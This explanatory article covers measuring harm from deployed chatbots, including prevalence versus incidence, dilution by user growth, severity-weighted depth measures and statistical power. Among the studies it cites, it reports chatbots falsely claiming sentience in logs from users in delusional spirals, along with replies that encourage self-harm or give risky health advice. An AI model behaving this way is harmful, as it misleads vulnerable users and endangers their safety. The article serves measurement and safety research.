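# Choosing harm metrics for deployed AI when prevalence rates barely move

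## What is a prevalence rate?

A prevalence rate is the share of a population that meets a definition of a condition at a given time or within a given period. Epidemiologists use it to describe how common a disease is. Social media companies apply the same idea to posts that break their rules, and chatbot makers apply it to signs of crisis among their users. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

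To calculate a prevalence rate, someone has to choose what counts as a case, what period to count over, and what to divide the count by. Two organisations that choose differently can observe the same events and publish different rates.

### The basic terms

The CDC, the US public health agency, distinguishes two kinds of prevalence in its epidemiology textbook. Point prevalence is the share of people who have a condition on a particular date, such as the share of a chatbot's users who are in a suicidal crisis this Monday. Period prevalence is the share who have it at any time during an interval, such as from Monday to Sunday. Incidence covers only new cases, such as users who enter a crisis this week after being well the week before.

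A small example in the textbook shows how much the three measures can differ. In a group of 20 people, 10 fell ill over about fifteen months. On 1 April 2005, seven of the 18 people still alive were ill, a point prevalence of 39%. All ten were ill at some time in the year from October 2004, so the period prevalence was 50%. Only four of them fell ill within that year, an incidence of 22 new cases per 100 people.

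Strictly, prevalence is a proportion, not a rate, because it has no unit of time, though the CDC acknowledges that the term "prevalence rate" is widely used. More importantly, prevalence depends on both how many cases begin and how long they last. It can be low because few people fall ill, or because those who do recover or die quickly. People who stop using an online service, such as a chatbot, also drop out of the next week's figure, whatever their reason for leaving.

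The denominator is the total one divides by, such as the number of users, conversations, messages, or adults in a country. The CDC advises restricting it to people who could become cases, so a rate of ovarian cancer leaves out men. By the same logic, a rate of bad advice about self-harm might cover only the users who raise the subject with the chatbot.

A threshold is the level beyond which a person or event counts as a case. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used an AI model to score ChatGPT's answers to real health questions from 1 (riskiest) to 7, and called a conversation high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. The scale came from earlier work, but the cutoff of 3 was the paper's own convention. In the four countries studied, between 4.4% and 6.0% of health conversations scored 1 and between 9.8% and 13.6% scored 2, but the headline rate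 counts both groups equally as high-risk.

In that case, the threshold hides severity, meaning how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it. A chatbot that recommends a useless herbal drink for a cough does less damage than one that talks a parent out of tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the second case.

Intensity is how much a person uses a system or spends on it, such as sending a chatbot ten messages a week or writing to it for six hours a day. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and, in an example about chatbots and suicide, measures it as the number of conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Exposure can grow without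 new users if existing users use a system more. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, as time goes on.

### One week of data, three rates

In an invented example, 10,000 people use a chatbot in one week. They hold 50,000 conversations and send 500,000 messages. Reviewers find signs of severe distress in 250 messages from 40 conversations held by 20 people.

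| Unit | With signs of distress | Total in the week | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 10,000 | 0.20% |
| Conversations | 40 | 50,000 | 0.08% |
| Messages | 250 | 500,000 | 0.05% |

The rate per user is four times the rate per message, and both are correct. The user rate is higher because one distressed message is enough to count its sender as a case, while the same person's many ordinary messages lower the message rate. The message rate can also be the higher of the two. If the same 20 people had sent 1,500 distressed messages out of the 500,000, the message rate would be 0.30%, which is higher than the unchanged user rate.

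Real data show the same gap on a larger scale. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Roughly one in five health conversations was high-risk, but the share of users with at least one such conversation ranged from 51.6% in Nigeria to 61.7% in Pakistan. The histories cover up to three years, and users who asked about health averaged about twenty health conversations, so each had many chances to receive a bad answer. These percentages include only the 754 volunteers who had any health conversation. Dividing by all 1,252 would lower the share of users affected to roughly a third.

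Each of these rates suits a different purpose. A service that wants to know how many people might need a counsellor should count users. An engineer who wants to know how often the product fails when somebody turns to it will do better to count conversations. Counting messages suits an estimate of how much text a monitoring system must catch. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes the choice explicit. The analyst names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable event and a timeframe, and combines them into one question, such as "Among users who mention self-harm to a chatbot, how many receive a reply that encourages it each month?"

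### Distress, bad responses and caused harm

The 20 people in the invented week showed signs of distress in what they wrote. Whether the chatbot answered them badly and whether it left them worse off are separate questions, though reports often conflate all three.

Suppose reviewers now read the chatbot's side of the 40 conversations and judge that it replied badly in six. Suppose also that researchers could interview everyone afterwards, which hardly ever happens. They learn that 17 of the 20 people were in crisis before they opened the chatbot, that eight of those called a helpline because it urged them to, and that two people got worse because of what it wrote. For that week, the distress rate is 0.20% of users, the bad-response rate is 15% of the conversations with signs of distress, and the caused-harm rate is 0.02% of users. Reporting that the chatbot harmed 0.20% of users would overstate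 the caused-harm rate tenfold and count eight people it helped as harmed.

Many people probably do arrive in distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support or other mental health help from it. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These figures don't show which came first, since heavy use might also deepen distress, but they are what we would expect if troubled people go looking for help. A rising distress rate may therefore mean that a chatbot is harming people, or that more people in trouble have come to trust it.

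A bad response is easier to observe than a change in somebody's life, but counting bad responses requires a stated standard for what makes one bad. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used 150 test conversations per chatbot to examine what happens when a person with suicidal thoughts turns down a referral to professional help. The researchers held that no single reply is correct at that point, so they did not grade replies as right or wrong. They reported how often each behaviour occurred, such as dropping the referral after the refusal.

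The standard may also have to vary with the person. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored part of their sample after giving the AI judge a profile of what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the low-risk ratings changed to high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

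The choice of detector can even affect which side of a conversation looks like the problem. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbot platforms, compares two automatic detectors of toxic language. Detoxify gave higher toxicity rates than OpenAI's moderation tool on users' turns at four of the five platforms, while OpenAI's tool gave higher rates on the chatbots' turns, also at four of the five.

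Harm caused by the system is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that nobody can monitor psychological harm from chatbots directly, since it may build up over repeated conversations and depends heavily on the user's circumstances. They propose tracking eight observable AI behaviours instead, which they call risk factors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella likewise treat their scores as measures of risk rather than realised harm. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to simulated users with delusions, also states that its safety measures capture how the chatbots respond, not what happens to patients.

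Other work uses the word "harm" more loosely. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a "high-intensity harm rate" of 30% to 100% for companion apps, chatbots that play a friend or partner. The figure is the share of test conversations with at least five red flags. It is an alarming rate of bad responses, but the users were invented personas, so no one could be harmed. Mengesha and colleagues count as harm every conversation in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm or fails to discourage them, and arrive at roughly 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2025. It is unknown how many of these left the user worse off. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis must consider net harm, which subtracts the harm the AI prevented.

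Researchers can also start with people who say they were harmed and examine their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) does this for 19 users, coding their messages and the chatbots' messages separately. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Neither percentage is a prevalence among chatbot users in general, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm. Chatbots' claims to sentience are more common in long conversations, but the logs don't establish whether these claims encourage over-engagement or result from it.

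### Why organisations like prevalence

Despite these complications, organisations have sound reasons to report prevalence, and social media companies have explained them most fully. Facebook (2019) compared its method to air-quality monitoring. The company samples views of content and has the content labelled, and prevalence is the share of views that went to rule-breaking material. Because the company samples views, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The sample also picks up material that users didn't report and software didn't detect.

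Unlike prevalence, some measures don't account for the harmful content a platform misses. By 2021, Facebook's own systems were finding over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began reporting this rate. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate doesn't show what the systems missed, and called prevalence its most important metric for that reason. *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), from Facebook's parent company Meta, described prevalence as the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?"

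Prevalence is also hard to inflate with anecdotes, because one terrible case on the front page does not change an estimate from a random sample. Counts of complaints or news stories, by contrast, rise when journalists take an interest or a product gains users. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report, how widely they use the system, and how often its use does harm. Because prevalence is a single percentage, readers can also compare it across quarters or countries. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi and Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest that draws one sample a day and breaks the result down by viewers' location and the age of the content, among other things.

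Prevalence rates can be compared over time only if the method of measuring them stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) records a rise in the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook and attributes it to better training in how to label such content, not to an increase in the content itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company's next figures will reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, so a jump or drop in those figures may again result from a change in method.

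Even when it is measured the same way each time, a prevalence rate does not show how serious the harm is, how long people spend with the chatbot, or who is affected. Suppose the chatbot in the invented week again has 20 users in distress out of 10,000 the following week. The rate would still be 0.20% if all 20 were now in far greater danger, if they had begun to spend whole nights in conversation, or if most of them were now children instead of adults. A company, regulator or researcher therefore needs other measures to detect such changes when the prevalence rate hardly moves.

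## How can a rate stay flat while harm grows?

A flat prevalence rate often means that a product harms people no more frequently than before. But harm can also grow in at least six ways while the rate stays flat, and each takes a different additional figure to detect.

### New users dilute the rate

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot each week and 0.15% of them, or 150,000 people, show signs of suicidal planning. A year later, the rate among those same users has risen to 0.27%, or 270,000 people. Another 100 million people have joined, mostly for recipes and homework, and only 0.03% of them, or 30,000 people, show such signs. The total has doubled to 300,000 people, but the overall rate is still 0.15% because the number of users has also doubled.

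Growth on this scale is realistic. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, four times as many as a year earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025). At least three-quarters of those users must have joined or returned within the year. By October ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so OpenAI's rate of 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has since passed 1 billion weekly users. At the same rate, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

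New users can pull an overall average down even while the average rises among existing users. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed more than a billion Reddit comments and grouped the writers by the year of their first post. The average comment became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014. Yet people who joined in 2008 were writing comments 16% longer by the end of that period, and comments also lengthened in every later group the researchers could follow, though only barely among those who joined in 2013. The overall average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments and greatly outnumbered earlier ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The same arithmetic applies to any average over a growing population, including a rate of harm.

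A cohort rate removes the dilution. It is the share of people in a fixed group, such as everyone who was using the service last January, who are cases now. In the chatbot example, it would have risen from 0.15% to 0.27%.

A cohort's rate can change simply because people leave. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are in distress. If half of the others lose interest and leave over the year while all 150 stay, the rate doubles to 0.30% even though nobody has got worse. The rate would fall if the distressed users left instead, even if none of them had recovered. Barbosa and colleagues found this effect on Reddit, where users who had been on the site longer posted more on average, mainly because less active users had quit early. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes the same distortion in data on how long people look at each item in a social media feed, and recommends checking for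 it routinely. A company that publishes a cohort rate should therefore also publish how many of the cohort left, and how many of those were cases when last seen.

### Cases turn over faster

Even with no growth in users, a flat rate can conceal a rise in the number of people affected. Jones, Sullivan and Curran (2019), in *Progress in the HIV epidemic*, give the standard relation for a steady state, in which new cases replace old ones at an even pace:

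Prevalence = incidence × average duration

Suppose that 0.015% of 100 million users become new cases every week and that each remains a case for ten weeks. Each weekly count includes that week's 15,000 new cases and those from the previous nine weeks, for a total of 150,000 people, or 0.15% of users. Now suppose that 0.03% become new cases every week but each remains a case for only five weeks. Each weekly count includes five groups of 30,000, which is also 150,000 people. But over a year, there are 780,000 new cases in the first scenario and 1.56 million in the second.

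People spend the same total time in distress in both situations, so the two are equally bad if the damage builds up with time. The second is twice as bad if the damage comes at the onset of distress, as when a person in crisis attempts suicide or walks out of a job.

The simple product I × T approximates prevalence well when a harm is rare. It overstates prevalence when harm is common, because only people who are not already cases can become new ones. *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies* gives the exact relation as P = I × T / (I × T + 1), where P is prevalence, I is incidence among people who are not yet cases and T is average duration. In the example, I × T is 0.0015, and the exact formula gives a prevalence of 0.1498% instead of 0.150%. When I × T is 1, it gives 50% instead of 100%.

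Swedish gambling surveys show turnover of this kind. *Spel om pengar och hälsa i Sverige över tid enligt Swelogs 2008–2018*, a short report by Folkhälsomyndigheten, the Swedish public health agency, describes adults whom researchers surveyed four times from 2008 to 2014. About 2% met the definition of problem gambling in the first survey and again about 2% a year later, but only a quarter of those who met it the second time had also met it the first time. After four surveys, nearly 5% had met the definition at least once. Some of this movement is probably noise, since a person close to the cutoff can cross it by answering one question differently. Even so, gambling had clearly affected more people than any single survey suggested.

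HIV prevalence can stay flat while many people are still being infected. In the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal, surveys showed prevalence levelling off from 2005, but *HIV Incidence Remains High in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* cites studies that still found more than six new infections a year for every 100 young women.

To detect faster turnover, a company needs to count new cases and measure how long they last. That requires a rule for when a case ends, and the rule affects the result. *Estimating Morbidity Rates Based on Routine Electronic Health Records in Primary Care* tried several rules on family doctors' records. When the researchers treated visits as separate illnesses after a gap of four weeks, they counted 60.6 new throat and nose infections per 1,000 people a year. With a gap of sixteen weeks they counted 50.3, because more visits merged into one illness, while prevalence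 rose from 54.9 to 61.6. A chatbot company would similarly have to decide whether a user who mentions suicide in March and again in May is one case or two. It is easier to count the different people who meet the definition at any time in a year, because that needs no such rule.

### Existing cases get worse

As with the 20 distressed users in the invented week, a rate does not move when existing cases get worse. The Swedish surveys are close to a real example. According to Folkhälsomyndigheten's *Spel om pengar och spelproblem i Sverige 2008–2018* (2021), the share of people with severe gambling problems doubled from 0.3% to 0.6% over the decade, and the average degree of problems within that group also increased. Over the same period, the share with gambling problems of any degree fell from 7.5% to just above 4%, so anyone who followed only this broad rate would have seen a clear improvement.

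The agency surveyed 8,165 people in the first survey and 5,081 in the last. In simple random samples of those sizes, the severe group would be only about 24 and 30 people, so the doubling of its share is much less certain than the fall in the broad rate. The example still illustrates why a company should publish more than its prevalence rate. It should also publish the share of people above a second, higher threshold and the average severity among the cases.

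### One group improves while another deteriorates

Suppose a chatbot has 90 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and 0.15% of each group are in distress. A year later, the adults' rate has fallen to 0.13% and the teenagers' has risen to 0.33%. That makes 117,000 adults and 33,000 teenagers in distress, or 150,000 people in total. The overall rate is still 0.15%, but the teenagers' rate has more than doubled. No one has joined or left, so a cohort rate for all users together would also be flat.

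Opposing trends in different groups usually offset each other only in part. In Sweden, the share of men with gambling problems fell between 2008 and 2018 while the share of women rose slightly. Flynn and Kort (2009), in *XVII International AIDS Conference*, report that new HIV infections were falling in most countries of sub-Saharan Africa but rising in some other regions. They add that many national surveillance systems did not collect separate data on the groups most at risk, such as people who inject drugs, so those systems could not have detected a divergence.

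The remedy is to publish rates for each group, choosing the groups in advance so that nobody can search afterwards for one that moved. Groups of conversations matter as well as groups of people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in conversations about software, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers alone doubled their use of Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the conversations about relationships stayed the same.

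In the same study, disempowerment potential became more common among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk topics also made up a growing share of those conversations, which could have explained the rise by itself. But breaking the data down by topic showed that the rate rose within the high-risk topics too, so the change in topics was not the whole explanation. This breakdown does not correct for a change in who gave ratings, which the researchers could not rule out. For instance, as models improve, fewer users may complain about plain failures, which would leave troubling conversations as a larger share of the rated ones.

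### The definition or the detector changes

If a company replaces its detection software, the published rate can stay level by accident. Suppose the old detector caught 80% of cases and the new one catches 60%. If the true rate rises by a third, from 0.1875% to 0.25%, the published rate is 0.15% both before and after the switch. When OpenAI published its own figures, it warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly affect the numbers, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable.

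A change of definition can have the same effect even when the underlying records are identical. *The impact of lookback windows on the prevalence and incidence* tracked chronic diseases among people with HIV using health records from British Columbia, Canada. It varied only the lookback window, the number of years of earlier records searched for a diagnosis. Between 2009 and 2012, the prevalence of kidney disease appeared to fall with a window shorter than three years, stay flat with a window of five years, and rise with a window of nine years or more.

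A company can guard against this by running the old and new methods side by side for a period, or by applying the new method to a stored sample from the year before. Comparing the results shows how much of any change comes from the method. If no old data survive, an analyst can work out how much detection would have had to change to account for the trend. *Counting drugs to understand the disease* did this for a rise in new cases of diabetes, and found that even unrealistically large changes in detection would not account for the whole rise. For a flat trend, the analyst can work out how far detection would have had to drop to hide an increase of a given size.

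### The survey is too small

Sometimes the rate has risen and the survey simply could not detect it. Suppose that the true share of people in distress rises from 0.15% to 0.18%, an increase of one-fifth. Researchers draw a fresh random sample before and after. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power), and accept a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none. The standard formula for the number of people they need in each survey is:

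n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two samples, and the last term is the square of the difference that the researchers hope to see. With p₁ = 0.0015 and p₂ = 0.0018, this becomes:

n = 7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001797) / 0.0003² ≈ 287,000

Surveys typically include 1,000 to 5,000 people. The table shows what surveys of different sizes could detect, starting from a rate of 0.15%. The values for the two smaller surveys are rough because the formula is less accurate with so few cases.

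| People per survey | Expected cases at 0.15% | Expected cases at 0.18% | Rate needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 | about 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 9 | about 0.46% |
| 287,000 | 431 | 517 | 0.18% |

With 5,000 people per survey, researchers would have a good chance of noticing an increase only if the rate tripled. Their chance of detecting the rise to 0.18% is about 7%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 people, more than one survey in five would find no cases. Finding "no significant change" in surveys this small is therefore almost no evidence about whether a rare harm has grown.

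Researchers can get more from a small survey by including extra people who are likely to be cases. The Swedish agency used official registers to estimate each person's risk of gambling problems, sampled more of the high-risk people, and then weighted the answers to represent the whole population. This works only where something known in advance predicts the harm. *Disordered gambling in a longitudinal birth cohort* followed the same people from childhood into their forties. The paper acknowledges that its samples were too small for firm tests of how gambling disorder comes and goes, and it mainly describes patterns.

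A company that scans all its conversations avoids the sampling error of a survey. Among 800 million users, a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% means 240,000 more cases, and the detector's accuracy matters far more than chance. But if clinicians label a sample by hand, sampling error matters again. In either case, readers need the margin of error and the smallest change the method could have detected.

### When nothing got worse

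All of these mechanisms are possible, but a flat rate is not evidence for any of them. Exact cancellation takes some luck. In the dilution example, the overall rate would have risen to 0.185% if the newcomers' rate had been 0.10% instead of 0.03%. Such a coincidence is much more plausible when the flat rate comes from two surveys with wide margins of error than when a precise rate stays level for three years while user growth changes.

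Harm sometimes does stay stable, and it can do so even when many individuals move between risk categories. *Economic Recession Affects Gambling Participation But Not Problematic Gambling* followed a population sample from 2007 to 2011 and found that the downturn changed how people gambled but not how many had gambling problems. Fewer than 30% of the low-risk and problem gamblers were in the same category at the end. Movement was more often towards recovery, and 57% of the low-risk gamblers had become gamblers without problems.

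More cases need not mean more harm. Flynn and Kort report that the share of the world's people living with HIV stayed at about 0.8% from 2000, while their number grew from 29.5 million in 2001 to 33 million in 2007. But new infections fell from 3 million in 2002 to 2.7 million in 2007, and the total grew partly because treatment kept people with the virus alive.

Many people probably arrive at a chatbot already in distress, so a service may double its users and its cases of distress without adding to the total number of people in distress. To find out, researchers would need the rate of distress among all adults in a country, including those who don't use the service.

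An analyst can also test the claim that nothing has changed. *Counting drugs to understand the disease* calculated how many people would have had diabetes if the rates of new cases, deaths and stopping treatment had stayed at their 1994 levels, and compared the result with the actual number. A chatbot company could likewise apply last year's rates of new cases and recovery to this year's users, separately for newcomers and established users. If the actual numbers of new and continuing cases in each group matched the projection, that would support the claim that nothing got worse.

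## Which measures show depth and concentration?

Poverty statistics can have the same weakness as prevalence rates. The most common one, the headcount, is the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. In *Poverty* (1976), the economist Amartya Sen called the headcount a very crude index because the number of people below the line can stay the same while their incomes fall much further below it.

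Sen set two conditions for a better measure. Measured poverty should rise when a poor person's income falls, and when a poor person's money goes to somebody richer. The headcount fails both. Economists also used the poverty gap, the total amount of money needed to bring every poor person up to the line. The gap meets the first condition but not the second, because a transfer from one poor person to a slightly less poor one leaves it unchanged.

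A headcount also creates a bad incentive. An official who wants to lower it cheaply will start with the people just below the poverty line, since they need the least help to cross it. A company judged by its prevalence rate has the same reason to start with its mildest cases.

### From shortfall to excess

In *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984), James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures that includes the headcount but can also reflect how poor people are. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, trace the idea to a project on food poverty in Kenya. They add that the formula also works where too much of something is the problem, if the analyst replaces the shortfall below a line with the excess above a threshold:

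P(a) = (1/n) × the sum of ((x − z)/z)^a over everyone with x above z

Here n is the size of the whole population, x is the amount a person spends or uses, and z is the threshold. Anyone at or below z adds nothing to the sum. The analyst chooses a, and a higher value gives more weight to the worst cases.

Suppose ten people with equal incomes pay for an online service. In the first year they spend 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 12 and 14% of their income on it. In the second year the last two spend 20% and 40%, and the other eight spend the same shares as before. The threshold is 10% of income.

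With a = 0, each person above the threshold counts as 1, so the formula gives the headcount, which is 2/10, or 20%, in both years. With a = 1, the formula gives the depth. In the first year, the two highest spenders exceed the threshold by 20% and 40%, so the depth is (0.2 + 0.4)/10 = 0.06. In the second year, they exceed it by 100% and 300%, so the depth is (1 + 3)/10 = 0.40. With a = 2, the formula squares each excess before averaging, which gives (0.04 + 0.16)/10 = 0.02 in the first year and (1 + 9)/10 = 1.0 in the second.

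| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount above 10% (a = 0) | 20% | 20% |
| Median spending | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Depth (a = 1) | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Squared depth (a = 2) | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Top person's share of all spending | 39% | 57% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Dividing the depth by the headcount gives the average excess per case. This rises from 0.3 to 2 times the threshold, so average spending per case rises from 13% to 30% of income.

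Squared depth also reflects how unequal the cases are. If the two highest spenders had each spent 30% in the second year, depth would still be 0.40, but squared depth would be 0.8 instead of 1.0. Squared depth therefore meets Sen's second condition, which depth alone does not.

These measures can also be broken down by group, because the overall value is the average of the group values, weighted by group size. Suppose five of the ten people are under 25, including the one who spends 40%, and the five older people include the one who spends 20%. The headcount is 20% in each group, but the depth is 0.60 among the younger people and 0.20 among the older ones, so the younger group accounts for three-quarters of the excess spending.

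### How much weight should the worst cases get?

The choice of a determines how much worse the second year appears. Depth (a = 1) rises almost sevenfold, and squared depth (a = 2) rises fiftyfold. Foster and colleagues interpret a as the strength of aversion to poverty. A person twice as far from the line counts twice as much if a is 1, four times as much if a is 2, and eight times as much if a is 3. If a is extremely high, only the worst-off person's condition matters.

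Sen's index weights people by rank instead. With two cases, the worse one's excess gets a weight of 2 and the milder one's a weight of 1, however far apart they are. In the example, rank weights give a sevenfold increase. Foster and colleagues think rank weights respond too little to a person's own condition and perhaps too much to the conditions of others.

Data cannot settle which of these weightings is right. Atkinson (1987) argued in *On the Measurement of Poverty* that measuring poverty involves many different judgments, which analysts need to recognise explicitly. A company that publishes a depth measure should likewise choose a and z before looking at the results, and publish both values.

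Squaring is riskier for an excess than for a shortfall. A person's income can't be more than 100% below the poverty line, so squaring a shortfall never makes it larger, but an excess can be many times the threshold. In the second year, the person who spends 40% accounts for nine-tenths of squared depth. If that person actually spent 30% and misreported it, the correct value would be 0.5 instead of 1.0. In a small survey, squared depth can therefore depend mostly on one answer, and the problem is worse for AI agents if a single event can cause most of the losses. Depth is the safer headline figure, reported with squared depth and the number of cases.

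The formula also needs a scale with meaningful distances between values, such as money or hours, since 20 hours is twice as long as 10. The 1-to-7 scores that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used for health advice are unsuitable because nobody has shown that a fall from 3 to 2 is as serious as a fall from 2 to 1. For such scores, publishing the share of conversations at each level is better.

Finally, more of x has to be worse. There is evidence of this for body weight. *The Income Gradient and Distribution-Sensitive Measures of Overweight in the U.S.* (Jolliffe, 2006), a preliminary conference paper, cites research in which each additional unit of body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) raised the risk of heart failure by 5% in men and 7% in women. Someone far above the overweight threshold of 25 is therefore at greater risk than someone just above it.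 Researchers would need similar evidence about hours of chatbot use before anyone could interpret depth of use as depth of harm.

### What depth has revealed about weight and medical bills

Jolliffe applied the formula to American adults measured in national health surveys. Between the early 1970s and 2001–2002, the share who were overweight rose by 40%, to 65% of adults. Depth more than doubled, and squared depth rose by 174%. The average overweight adult was 17% above the threshold in the 1970s and 25% above it by the end of the period, with the increase especially marked among the heaviest.

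The comparison between rich and poor also depended on the measure. In the most recent data, the rich were slightly more likely than the poor to be overweight, but overweight poor people were 31% above the threshold on average, compared with 23% for overweight rich people. *Measuring Socioeconomic Inequality in Obesity*, which covers 1971 to 2012, similarly found that the income gap in American obesity rates had almost disappeared, while the gap in the depth and severity of obesity had not. A health agency that compared only prevalence rates could have concluded that poor people no longer needed particular attention.

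Jolliffe points out that depth is also less sensitive than the headcount to small differences near the threshold. No one's health changes suddenly at a body mass index of 25, yet the headcount includes someone at 25.1 and excludes someone at 24.9. A small measurement error near the threshold can therefore add or remove a whole case, but it barely changes the depth. In a group of ten with a threshold of 10%, mistakenly recording someone's spending as 10.1% instead of 9.9% adds ten percentage points to the headcount and 0.001 to the depth.

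Depth still depends on the choice of threshold. Raising z from 10% to 11% would leave the first year's headcount at 20% but lower that year's depth from 0.06 to 0.036.

Researchers who study medical bills have measured both how many households are harmed and how severely for two decades. They call a household's health spending catastrophic if it exceeds a certain share of the household's resources. Saksena, Hsu and Evans (2014), in *Financial Risk Protection and Universal Health Coverage*, report that studies have set this threshold at anywhere from 10% to 40%. They argue that headcounts alone are incomplete, and describe a second measure, the overshoot, which is the number of percentage points by which spending exceeds the threshold. They also point out that a count of households pushed into poverty by medical bills leaves out those that were already poor and became poorer.

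Wagstaff and Van Doorslaer (2003), in *Catastrophe and impoverishment in paying for health care*, developed indices that measure the intensity of catastrophic health spending as well as its frequency. The indices can also account for whether the heaviest payments fall disproportionately on poor households. Depth alone doesn't show this, because it is the same whether the person far above the threshold is a banker or a student.

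Figures from *Impoverishing effects of catastrophic health expenditures in Malawi* show how the average excess per case can mislead. About 9.4% of households spent more than 10% of their non-food budget on health, exceeding that threshold by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only 3.4% spent more than 20%, but they exceeded that threshold by an average of 12.6 points. The average excess rose because the higher threshold excluded the milder cases.

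The same thing can happen over time when people recover. If the person who spends 12% in the first year of the example cuts back to 9%, the average excess among the cases rises from 3 points to 4, though nobody has got worse. Total depth falls from 0.06 to 0.04, correctly showing the improvement. A report of worsening severity among cases should therefore include the number of cases. Ogwang and Mwabu (2025), in *A Simple Measure of Catastrophic Health Expenditures*, propose an index for this kind of comparison that splits into three factors, which measure how common, how intense and how unequal the excess spending is.

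### Several thresholds and high percentiles

Companies sometimes publish the share of users who spend more than a certain number of hours or dollars. This figure is a headcount, with all of a headcount's weaknesses, even though it may look like a measure of intensity. It is much more informative when the company publishes it at several thresholds. In the example, the share of people who spend more than 10% of their income stays at 20%, but the share who spend more than 15% rises from zero to 20%, and the share who spend more than 25% rises from zero to 10%.

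*Measuring financial protection against catastrophic health expenditures* plots a curve of the share of people above every possible threshold. The same graph shows depth, because the total overshoot is the area under such a curve beyond the chosen threshold, as the World Bank manual *Health Equity and Financial Protection* explains. In the second year of the example, two of the ten people are above every threshold between 10% and 20%, and one is above every threshold between 20% and 40%. The area is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 percentage points, which equals the depth of 0.40 multiplied by the threshold of 10%.

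Sometimes the curve makes it unnecessary to choose between measures. Foster and colleagues describe a result of Atkinson's about comparing two populations. Adapted to excess, it means that if one year's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold above z, and higher at some, depth and squared depth are both greater in that year. So is any other measure that adds up individual excesses and rises when a case gets worse. If the curves cross, which year is worse may depend on the threshold and on the weight given to the worst cases.

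A metric's definition can affect how well it captures hardship, as a recent change in international statistics shows. The United Nations used to track the share of people whose households spent more than 10% or 25% of their budget on health. According to the World Health Organization, the lower threshold was meant to capture hardship among poorer people. But the World Bank's *Tracking Universal Health Coverage with updated indicators in the World Development Indicators* explains that the old indicator did not fully reflect their burden, since even a modest medical bill can force a poor household to cut back on food. Under the new indicator, approved in 2025, a household counts if it spends more than 40% of what is left after basic needs on health.

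A 2023 monitoring report used the old indicator and found that hardship had become more common since 2000. The 2025 report by WHO and the World Bank used the new one and found a decline from 34% of the world's population in 2000 to 26% in 2022. The underlying data had also been updated, so the new definition may not explain the whole reversal. Under the new definition, the share of people whose medical bills pushed them into poverty or deeper into it fell from 28.9% to 20.4%, while the share with large bills that did not impoverish them rose from 4.6% to 5.6%.

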